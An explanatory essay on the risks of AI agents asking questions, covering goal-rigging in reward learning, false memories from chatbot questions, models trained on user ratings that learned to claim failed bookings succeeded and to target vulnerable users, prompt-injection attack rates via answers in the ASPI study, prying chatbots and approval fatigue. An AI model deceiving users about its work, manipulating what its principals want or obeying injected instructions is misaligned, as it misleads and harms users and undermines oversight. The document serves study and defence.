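An agent may still be able to manipulate an unriggable process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is then rewarded for winning with that side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because the agent has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win whether or not it makes the swap. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

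A riggable process can make an agent choose an action that is worse than another by every standard it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right. Asking her then gives 9 instead of 10 by the banker's standard, and 0 instead of 1 by the doctor's. A child who knows what each parent will say still asks her, because that leads to 9 as a banker, while asking the father leads to 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes such a choice. Every riggable process would lead to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

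They also mention an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a secret password. It gets a reward when the user enters the correct password, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password.

### The counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They illustrate it with an agent that must maximize the reward written in an envelope. If the reward was written an hour ago, the agent can't change its goal. If the goal is whatever the envelope will say in an hour, the agent can write its own. Under their proposal, the goal is whatever someone would have written in the next hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but doing so doesn't help it learn what that person would have written.

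In general, the designers choose a default policy, and the agent's goal is whatever it would have learned by following that policy. The agent can depart from the policy, but this doesn't change the goal.

The researchers tested this in a small grid. An agent starts next to a pile of money, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Its father is one square away and its mother is two squares away in the other direction. Each move reduces its reward by 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, its reward function weights the two careers equally. The default policy is to go to the mother, so the counterfactual agent's goal is whatever she would say. The rewards in the table are also calculated as if her answer were correct.

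| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Its reward | Counterfactual agent | Its reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| A separate coin toss for each | Asks the father | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
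| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent asks more than it needs to. It has already learned what its mother will say, but banking becomes its goal only when it hears her say it.

When both parents would say "doctor", the agent asks too little. If it asks nobody, it values the money at 4.9, whereas asking its father and fetching the stethoscope would earn 0.7. A free and truthful answer can't lower an agent's expected result if it changes only what the agent knows, but here the answer also changes what the money is worth.

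With the coin tosses, the standard agent asks its father because he is closer, and it expects to earn 5.2. Its mother would have disagreed half the time, so it actually earns 2.45. This comparison favours the counterfactual agent because the designers decided that the mother was right. If she were wrong, an uninfluenceable agent would still pursue the wrong career.

The remedy also requires the designers to decide many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. An agent may therefore gain by influencing the corrections people make to its goal as it works.

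### Leading questions and false memories

How much an agent could gain in practice depends on how easily its questions change people's answers. In an experiment by the psychologists Loftus and Palmer, people watched a film of a car accident and then estimated the cars' speed. Their estimates varied with the verb used in the question, such as "hit" or "contacted".

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested leading questions from chatbots. In the study, 200 people watched a silent video of an armed robbery. Three groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question was about a security camera in front of the store where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot. One group used an online form, another a chatbot with a fixed script, and the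 third a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer. A control group skipped the questions. The table gives the average share of the five false details that people then remembered as real.

| Who asked the misleading questions | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with a language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

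The questions alone at least doubled the number of false memories on the same day. The form and the scripted chatbot did not differ significantly, so people seem to have responded to the question rather than the machine. The chatbot with the language model had a larger effect, but the additional effect came from what it said after people answered. The researchers had told it to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When someone confirmed the camera, it praised their attention to detail and added that the footage might show the robbers' vehicle.

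These results are about memories of a crime, not wishes, but users often rely on memory when they answer an agent. If the agent asks the manager whether to delete "the drafts you replaced in March", she may wrongly remember replacing them and say yes.

Some of the same researchers later tested false statements instead of leading questions. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had chatbots slip misinformation into conversations with 180 people. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, this produced false memories of an article that participants had read and made them less confident in their correct memories. Participants took the memory test immediately afterwards, and the material had no personal importance to them.

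### Whether being asked changes what people do

Even a neutral question might influence someone by drawing attention to one course of action. Psychologists call this the question-behavior effect. In one study, asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%.

Most such effects are much smaller. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. An effect of that size would raise the share of people who do something from 50% to about 60%. The estimate fell to 0.15 after a correction for studies that had probably gone unpublished. Asking people to predict their behavior had a larger effect than asking about their intentions, which had no clear effect by itself. Questions about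 risky or undesirable behavior had no clear effect either. Asking more questions didn't strengthen the effect, although most of the studies asked only one question about intentions or predictions.

Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary also titled *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, compared this result with their own review. Wood and colleagues had found an effect of 0.29 for health behavior, while Rodrigues and colleagues had found 0.09. Rodrigues and colleagues had included only randomized trials, but Wood and colleagues had also included studies without random assignment. The two teams also disagreed about what counts as health behavior. When Rodrigues and colleagues sorted their trials similarly to Wood and colleagues, their estimate rose to 0.14, so the sorting explains only part of the gap.

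The effect shrank further as better trials appeared. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomized comparisons covering more than 100,000 people and found an effect of 0.06, enough to raise the share of people who do something from 50% to about 52%. The estimate was −0.02, indistinguishable from zero, in trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, and 0.09 in the others.

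So a neutral question about old files probably does little to make the manager want them deleted. That conclusion doesn't extend to leading questions, because these researchers compared asking with not asking and didn't word their questions to get a particular answer.

### Models that learn from users' approval

The children and parents in the grid are simple programs, but language models can also learn to influence users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model had already been through safety training, and at the start it behaved well in nearly all of their tests.

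In one test, a user asks the agent to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give a bad rating if the agent admitted the error, so it learned three ways to avoid this:

- It claimed that the booking had succeeded.
- It cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
- It acted as if nothing had gone wrong and asked for more information.

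The last two hide the error instead of helping the agent find out what the user wants. They can look like clarifying questions, so someone who judged the agent by how often it asked might even count them in its favour.

The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The agent stopped lying about bookings but learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. In another test, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking, and the agent learned to leave out the bad consequences.

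Williams and colleagues also simulated people talking to a chatbot therapist. Only 2% of them gave good ratings to replies that encouraged harmful behavior. The model learned to recognise these people and gave such replies only to them. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored the same as the original model.

All of these users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice. The results show what training can produce when users rate a model this way, but not how often real users do. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which also trains models on simulated audiences, suggests that real people might reduce the problem because they can draw on outside knowledge and penalize invented facts.

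In *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), real users of a chatbot often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying reply and saved it for the final answer. A model that predicted thumbs-ups therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The developers judged these predictions unsuitable as a direct training target and used them only to help rank candidate replies. Training on approval could therefore make an agent ask too few useful questions as well as too many manipulative ones.

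### What the persuasion experiments add

Much larger experiments have measured how far AI can change people's minds, though they tested persuasion in general, not the effect of asking questions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people's views on British policy by 8.3 percentage points, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. In a test with real money, AI raised the average donation from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

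AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it was limited to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. A clarifying question usually contains few claims, so these figures probably overstate what one question can do. Even so, those debaters moved opinions by nearly 10 points with messages averaging 59 words.

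In 71% of the conversations with human persuaders, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. This result doesn't show the effect of questions alone, because it groups them with stories and values. The questions were also open ones, which don't suggest an answer the way leading questions do.

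Covert persuasion had a far smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

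Part of the reason is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to raise basic income. It mentioned the topic in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. Even among people who did receive its arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it.

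An agent that asks a question chooses the subject, so it doesn't have to wait for the user to raise it. In a side experiment closer to this situation, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a favourable view and others a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign. Three weeks later, the effect was 0.101.

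An agent's influence on an answer also needs to last only until the agent acts, so persuasion that fades quickly can still be enough. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues followed up, the effect of AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That decline matters a great deal in an election campaign, but it doesn't help a manager whose agent deletes her files a minute after she says yes.

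Nobody knows how well these results apply to questions about files or travel. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine Google DeepMind studies with more than 10,000 participants, in which researchers told AI models to manipulate people's choices. A model's success in one area, such as investment, didn't predict its success in another, such as health.

### Silent guesses also shape people

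An agent that never asks questions has fewer ways to steer answers, but it can still influence its user. Yudkowsky's argument applies to any step that involves users. The chatbot therapist that Williams and colleagues trained did harm by giving encouragement, not by asking questions.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a system that learns someone's preferences could gradually shift those preferences towards whatever is commercially or politically valuable, while appearing to serve that person. A silent agent in the shared folder might clear out drafts every month because that is the easy job. After a year, the manager would no longer expect to find any drafts and would say that she likes the folder that way, though she never had a chance to object.

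When an agent asks a question, the user at least learns that there is a choice. The question also leaves text that other people can check. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so auditors can look for it by comparing replies to the same prompts. Auditors could similarly test an agent's questions by changing which job is easier and seeing whether the wording changes. If an agent asks nothing, they can examine only its actions. But an audit of average behavior could miss an agent that steers only the 2% of users who are easiest to steer.

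### Telling counsel from manipulation

Designers could train an agent not to manipulate people if they could define manipulation exactly. King describes a range from rational persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people make choices in their own interest, to harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick people into harmful choices.

Many questions fall between these extremes. Suppose the manager asks the agent to delete the old files, and it replies, "Would you rather archive them?" She hadn't thought of that, and now she prefers it. The agent has changed what she wants, but most people would call this good advice. If the agent suggested archiving because that was less work for it than checking each file, the same question would look more like manipulation.

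Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, reviews attempts to distinguish steering a person from giving them good advice and finds that none solves the problem. Designers could penalize an agent for any difference between what a person wants and what that person would have wanted if the agent had done nothing. But true information also changes what people want, so this would penalize good advice too. Designers could instead compare the person's wishes with what the person would conclude after unlimited time to reflect. Byrnes finds this more reasonable but doesn't know how to train an agent to aim for it.

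Another proposal is that the agent should give relevant information without caring what the person decides. This fits the ordinary idea of manipulation well. But Byrnes argues that an agent can't explain something new and difficult unless it cares whether the person understands it, and that what people believe affects what they want. An agent could also learn from people which kinds of influence they consider acceptable, but this may not restrain it for long if it can gradually change those judgments.

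The counterfactual remedy of Armstrong and colleagues has the same problem. If the agent's goal is what the manager would have said without it, its suggestion about the archive can't count, however useful it is. The designers could choose a default policy that asks her a standard question with archiving among the options. Her answer would then set the goal, and the agent couldn't change that goal by rewording the question. But the designers would have to decide in advance which options and facts she should hear, and they may know less about her folder than the agent does.

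## Hostile instructions in answers, and private information drawn out by questions

An outsider can tamper with an answer too. Suppose the agent asks the manager which reports to delete, and because she can't remember, she copies the line about old files from the team's planning document into her reply. If someone has altered that document, her reply may contain an instruction she didn't notice, such as to send the folder's contents to a stranger. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for placing hostile instructions in text that an agent reads so that it carries them out.

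An answer is a good place to hide a hostile instruction because the agent has requested the text, needs it to continue and has reason to treat it as the user's word. *TrustMI* (2026) adjusted a signal inside the model Qwen3.5-27B that tracks how much it trusts its user. The agent then read a list of bank transactions that contained a hidden hostile instruction. It tried to send money to the attacker when the signal was turned up, but refused and finished the user's task when the signal was turned down.

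Sehwag, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *ASPI*, a study led by the company Scale AI, describe three ways in which hostile text could get into an answer:

- The user looks up the answer in a document, calendar or email that the attacker has altered, and passes the text on.
- The agent asks in a shared channel, where other people or programs can reply, or by email, where an attacker can forge a reply.
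- Software between the user and the agent assembles the answer from forms or retrieved text, and the attacker changes it there.

The attacker doesn't need access to the agent in any of these cases. A user who passes the text on is acting honestly, and the part of her reply that answers the question may be correct.

### The ASPI experiment

Sehwag and colleagues built 728 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary task with something an attacker wants done. The tasks cover office work (407), banking (130), messaging (97) and travel (94). From each task, the researchers removed one detail that the agent couldn't look up, most often a date, a time or a recipient. For example, a request for the time of the user's next yoga class no longer mentioned yoga, so the agent had to ask which class.

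The researchers ran each scenario with the full instruction and with the shortened one. They placed the hostile text either in data that the agent read while working, such as an email, or in the answer to its question, alongside the missing detail. The answer came back either through the software tool that the agent used to ask or as an ordinary message from the user. Once an agent had asked, the researchers saved its state and tried each version from that point, so the agent's earlier steps couldn't explain any difference between the versions.

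The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

| Model | In data, with the full instruction | In data, after the agent asked | In an answer through the asking tool | In an answer sent as a user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 4.9% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% | 59.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 3.7% | 24.3% | 82.8% |
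| o3 | 1.8% | 1.5% | 34.0% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 7.4% | 35.7% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 14.5% | 42.2% | 55.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 12.2% | 63.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.9% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.4% | 50.9% | 77.3% | 78.2% |

The study mainly compares hostile data given to a model that has a full instruction with a hostile answer given to a model through the asking tool. Attacks on o3 succeeded 1.8% of the time with hostile data and 34.0% with a hostile answer. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rate rose from 2.2% to 35.7%, while for Claude Opus 4.7 it stayed at about 2%. The models asked in only 54% to 81% of scenarios, and the last three columns leave out the rest. Leaving them out doesn't seem to explain the gap, because it remained in the 68 scenarios where all ten models asked.

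Agents might follow more hostile instructions after asking a question because uncertainty makes them less careful in general, or because they trust answers in particular. To separate these effects, Sehwag and colleagues used matched scenarios to compare how agents handled hostile data before and after asking. After asking, attack success rose by 5.0 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 2.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 16.1 points for DeepSeek V3.2, 7.8 for Qwen3-235B and 4.6 for Kimi K2.5, and showed no clear change for the other five models. Having asked a question therefore makes some agents less careful and others more careful. Most of the danger comes from the answer itself, which accounts for about 28 points of the total 33-point rise in attack success for Gemini 3 Flash.

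Better disguise may explain part of that increase. The attacker's goal stayed the same, but a language model playing the user worked it into a natural reply to the agent's question. Wording can matter a great deal. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a program rewrite hostile text for up to six rounds, keeping what worked. One filter had blocked every standard attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the rewritten attacks succeeded.

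Claude Opus 4.7's low score depends on how the answer arrives. *When AI Agents Ask, Attackers Can Answer* (Siegel, 2026), Scale AI's own summary, calls it the only model that stayed robust in both settings. But the attack succeeded 58.3% of the time when the hostile answer came as an ordinary user message. This isn't clearly a fault in the model, since an agent is supposed to do what its user says. Still, an agent that usually resists a hostile instruction in an email may obey the same instruction when its user pastes it into a chat.

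These attacks can also be hard to notice. Sehwag and colleagues found that most agents asked the right question but, after a hostile answer, often did both the user's task and the attacker's. The manager would see that the drafts were gone and have no reason to suspect anything else. Siegel warns that a test that only checks whether the agent finished its task would count this as a success.

The study covers only the simplest kind of question, with one missing detail and one round of asking. Sehwag and colleagues expect longer exchanges to be more dangerous, because they give an attacker more chances. They also didn't test attackers who adapt to an agent's habits, or agents that ask without a special tool. Simulated users gave all the answers, and newer models have since replaced the strongest ones in the table. The figures measure what happens once an answer contains hostile text, not how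 often answers contain it in practice.

### Filtering the answer

Sehwag and colleagues tried two defences on the two Gemini models. A prompt guard removed suspicious passages from messages before the agent read them. A tool filter took away tools that the task didn't seem to need, but always left the agent able to ask questions.

| Model and defence | Attacks that succeeded through the asking tool | Tasks completed after an honest answer |
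|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no defence | 35.7% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompt guard | 27.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, tool filter | 23.9% | 49.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no defence | 24.3% | 78.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt guard | 12.3% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, tool filter | 19.3% | 68.8% |

The prompt guard halved attack success for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it also cut completed tasks by nearly half. Answers are hard to filter because the detail the agent needs and the instruction it should ignore arrive in the same message. The tool filter did less damage to ordinary work, but it can't remove a tool that the task requires, and an attacker may want to use that same tool. For example, an agent that needs email to send the manager a report can also email a stranger.

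Some defences restrict what the agent may do, however convincing the hostile text is. ROPE, which Ma and colleagues tested, allows a sensitive detail such as a payment recipient only if it can trace it to the user. ROPE and two similar defences kept the attack success rate to 11% or less across all kinds of request, and two of the three, including ROPE, lowered the task completion rate by at most seven percentage points. However, Ma and colleagues assumed that the user's words were safe. If the manager unknowingly pastes an attacker's account number into her answer, a defence like ROPE could treat the number as coming from her.

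Another approach is to limit what an answer can contain. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes "firewall" designs that force incoming messages into a fixed structure for the task. For the shared folder, the agent could offer "replaced drafts" and "earlier years" as buttons, and the software could pass back only the choice. This would keep hidden instructions out of the answer, but the person answering couldn't reply "neither, please archive them", and the agent might gain influence by choosing the options.

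### What people tell a chatbot that asks

Questions also draw out information that people might otherwise keep to themselves. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, had 502 people each talk to one of 12 chatbots. The chatbots combined three language models with four approaches:

- The ordinary chatbot had no instructions to collect anything.
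- The direct chatbot asked for personal details at every turn.
- The "user-benefit" chatbot was told to help with each request first and then ask for details.
- The "reciprocal" chatbot also offered sympathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

People told the ordinary chatbot almost nothing about themselves. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most details, in similar amounts. The reciprocal one collected fewer, but still significantly more than the ordinary one. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and some also mentioned their health or income. The largest model collected more than the two smaller ones, partly because it asked several questions at once.

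More than 90% of the people who talked to one of the three data-collecting chatbots gave some personal information. When the researchers instead offered a voluntary form before the chat, promising a more personal conversation, only 24% gave any.

The raw amounts overstate how effective the pushier chatbots were, because people often lied to them. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefit chatbot, four to the reciprocal one and three to the ordinary one. People expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the user-benefit one. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, and people trusted it about as much as the ordinary one.

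People objected most when a question had nothing to do with their request. One participant who wanted career advice complained that the chatbot had asked for a name and age instead of skills. A good clarifying question is relevant to the request, so people are likely to answer it honestly. This helps honest agents, but a dishonest agent can ask relevant questions too, so relevance is weak evidence that an agent is honest.

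Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Power of Words*, tested chatbots that secretly tried to obtain a particular kind of information while helping with study, work or everyday life. The participants were 84 adults in China, with an average age of 24, who each had nine conversations. One chatbot changed its tactics according to how willing and able the person seemed to be to share information. It obtained the kind of information it was after in 73.3% of conversations, compared with 32.7% for a chatbot that had the same secret aim but no special tactics. (The paper also gives a lower figure of 20.2% for that second chatbot.)

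The adaptive chatbot drew out an average of 3.24 personal details per conversation, including 1.02 of the kind it targeted. Across all the chatbots that targeted a particular kind of detail, success rates ranged from 98.4% for facts about someone's lifestyle to 43.7% for details that can prove someone's identity. Chatbots without a particular target never obtained identity details. Participants didn't detect the manipulation, and many assumed the chatbot needed the information to give good advice.

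A chatbot can also draw out information without asking a question. One of the tactics was to state a false assumption about the person and wait for a correction, which obtained the targeted information in 46.2% of conversations. An agent that guesses aloud can learn private facts the same way.

Neither study checked whether most of the details users gave were true, and both used chatbots that researchers had designed to pry. An honest agent has no reason to ask for a name and age when the task doesn't need them. But Zhan and colleagues made their chatbots pry by changing only the written instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, and this worked even with small models that anyone can download. Users can't see those instructions, so they can't easily tell whether an agent is honest or designed to pry.

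### What a question gives away

A question can also disclose the user's private information to the person who answers it. Suppose this year's report will announce job cuts that the staff don't know about yet. If the agent asks a colleague, "Is the draft with the job cuts the current one?", it reveals the cuts. It only needed to ask which of the seven drafts is current.

Agents share more personal information than necessary when they send requests to other software. *ToolMinimize* (2026) counted an average of 5.88 personal details per request, of which about 3.7 were unnecessary. Health information appeared even in requests about travel, work and money. The paper studied requests to tools rather than questions to people, but a question to a colleague can also include unnecessary personal details.

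The extra details are often easy to remove. A program that rewrote each request before the agent sent it reduced the study's exposure score from about 14 to 0.59, and the agents still completed every task. A stricter privacy checker lowered the score to 0.47, but the agents completed only 3% of their tasks.

### When another agent asks the questions

An agent may also have to answer questions, for example from a travel company's booking agent. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested what a personal assistant gives away in such a conversation. Assistants planned a trip, a home purchase or insurance cover for 12 invented users with emails, calendars, medical histories and bank records. The other agent helped with the plan but also tried to obtain private facts or get the assistant to do something harmful. The test included 611 attacks on privacy and 253 on security.

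Each request for private information came with a plausible reason. In one example, the outside agent asks for details of family visits so it can recommend a suitable guest room. The assistant should say only that the user needs space for guests, but it may reveal that someone's parents visit from Vancouver every month. Refusing to say anything would protect the family's privacy but make it harder to find the right house.

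In the travel tasks, privacy attacks succeeded 88.5% of the time against GPT-5, 67.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 55.8% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 27.6% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. The pattern is imperfect, since Claude Sonnet 4 completed about as much of each travel plan as GPT-5 but leaked far less.

Assistants leaked information most often when it was relevant to the task. In the insurance tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 revealed too much in 94% of cases where it should have given a general version of a useful fact. It revealed 83% of facts that were related to insurance but unnecessary, and 58% of unrelated facts. In the travel tasks, telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to consider whether each disclosure was necessary reduced the attack success rate from 67.2% to 43.5%.

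Attacks that tried to cause harmful actions, such as cancelling appointments or adding unwanted services, succeeded less often than attacks that sought private information. In the travel tasks, they worked 55.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 4.4% against Claude Sonnet 4. An assistant that resists harmful actions can therefore still reveal private information.

All of the people and records were invented, and the models date from 2025. The assistants also worked without their users, whereas in practice an assistant could ask its user, "The agent wants to know how often your parents visit. May I tell it?" Gomaa and colleagues didn't test whether such requests would help, and they name human oversight as a subject for future work.

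### Searching instead of asking

An agent that never asks questions may come across private information while looking for facts elsewhere. To find out what "old" means, it might search the manager's email for remarks about the folder and read about a colleague's illness or the manager's plans to leave the company. If the agent asks her instead, she decides how much to say, and can reply "the drafts" without explaining why.

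An agent that has read private material may pass it on. Researchers often judge such disclosures by contextual integrity, a theory developed by Helen Nissenbaum. Under this theory, sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from, as *Loose Lips* (2026) explains. For example, a patient can tell a doctor about an illness, but the doctor shouldn't tell the patient's employer.

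*Capable but Careless* (2026) applied this standard to 15 agents that operate computers. The requests were ordinary and involved no attacker, but most of the agents often disclosed information they should have kept private. Among the agents that completed more than 75% of their tasks, the most careless had a leakage rate 84 percentage points higher than the most careful. Recent models can fail this way too. In an example from *AgentCIScope* (2026), someone in a personnel department asks an agent built on GPT-6 Astra to send an update about a job candidate, using information from emails and documents. The agent includes sensitive details that the update didn't need.

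Files can contain hostile instructions as well. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions planted in file names, file contents, settings, archives and program output, where agents would come across them during long computing tasks. Across 19 models, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% for the most resistant model to 41.9% for the least. In a set of especially vulnerable cases, clearer written warnings to the agent reduced attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%, though some models then completed fewer tasks. None of these attacks came through an answer, so an agent can be at risk without asking any questions.

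Vague requests seem to increase this risk. Ma and colleagues compared precise instructions, such as changing an address to one that the user supplies, with requests to do whatever a to-do list says. Attacks on an undefended agent using GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds of request. The tasks also differed in other ways. An agent might make a vague request precise by reading out the to-do list and asking which items are genuine, though Ma and colleagues didn't test this.

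Whether asking or searching is safer depends on how likely each is to bring in hostile text and how readily the agent obeys that text. In Sehwag and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed hostile text about 16 times as often when it came in an answer through the asking tool as when it came in data that the agent read under a full instruction. At that ratio, asking carries a lower risk of attack only if hostile text is less than about one-sixteenth as likely to appear in the answer as in the files. That may well be true if the manager answers from memory in a private chat and the agent would otherwise search hundreds of documents that outsiders can edit. It is much less likely if the agent asks in a channel where anyone can reply.

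The comparison also assumes that the question replaces the search. If the agent asks the manager what she means and still reads the same documents, it faces both risks.

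## What questions cost the people who answer them

Even an honest question with a safe answer takes up the manager's time, interrupts her other work, delays the agent while it waits, and leaves her with less attention for the next question. The decision rule for asking subtracts a single number to account for all of these.

Time is the easiest burden to measure. If a person takes ten seconds to read and answer a question, 20 questions take a little over three minutes. Recovering from the interruptions can take far longer. If she is checking a budget and needs two minutes to find her place again after each question, 20 questions spread over the day take about 43 minutes, including 40 minutes spent finding her place.

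Delay affects the job as well as the person, because the agent can't delete anything until the manager answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* mentions that a developer can't start a large task and walk away if the agent asks permission for every file change and command. Delay can also be dangerous. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars got in the way of emergency services while they waited for remote confirmation.

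People who receive many requests also start to read each one less closely, which engineers call approval fatigue. While the time spent answering and the interruptions mostly make an agent less useful, approval fatigue makes it less safe, because a permission request protects the folder only if the manager notices what she is approving.

### How more questions can catch fewer mistakes

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An agent makes 200 decisions a day that it could ask the manager about, and one of them is dangerous. The manager can carefully answer 20 questions a day.

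Suppose an agent makes 200 decisions a day, one of them dangerous, and a reviewer answers its questions. If the agent asks only about the 20 decisions it considers riskiest, these include the dangerous one 80% of the time. She reads all 20 questions carefully, so she catches it 80% of the time. If the agent asks about all 200, she reads only one question in ten carefully and catches the dangerous decision 10% of the time. Over 250 working days, she misses about 50 dangerous decisions in the first case and about 225 in the second.

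With these numbers, asking more than 25 questions is always worse than asking 20. If the agent asks 26, she can read at most 20 carefully, so she catches the dangerous one at most 77% of the time, even if the agent always includes it.

The shorter list is safer only because the agent can roughly tell which decisions are risky. If it picked 20 at random, they would include the dangerous one 10% of the time, and she would do no better than with all 200. In the CoinRun experiments, agents that asked when they were unsure often asked at the wrong moments, so designers can't assume an agent has this ability. Order also matters, because if the agent listed all 200 with the riskiest first, and she read carefully from the top until she tired, she would still catch the dangerous one 80% of the time.

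### What people do with permission prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. When Claude Code asked users to approve a plan instead of a single action, they rejected 39% of the plans.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of the commands were harmless and useful, a careful reader would approve 97% of them. A plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single command does. Testing how closely people read requires showing them a request they should refuse.

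Anthropic studied how 1,053 paid professional testers responded to permission prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their approvals. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

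The drop from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, but even at 17%, most testers approved a dangerous command after seeing few prompts, so asking less often would have solved only a small part of the problem. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when their own files are at stake. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it was comparing the testers with an automated check that it wanted to make the default.

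That check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the total blocked to only 943, or 89.6%, and 110 dangerous commands would still have gone through. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely, but points out that the check still misses 11%.

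An agent that asks too often can end up not asking at all, because many users soon limit its prompts or switch them off. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and most of these rules allowed almost any command. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had switched off all prompts at some point or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with every prompt switched off.

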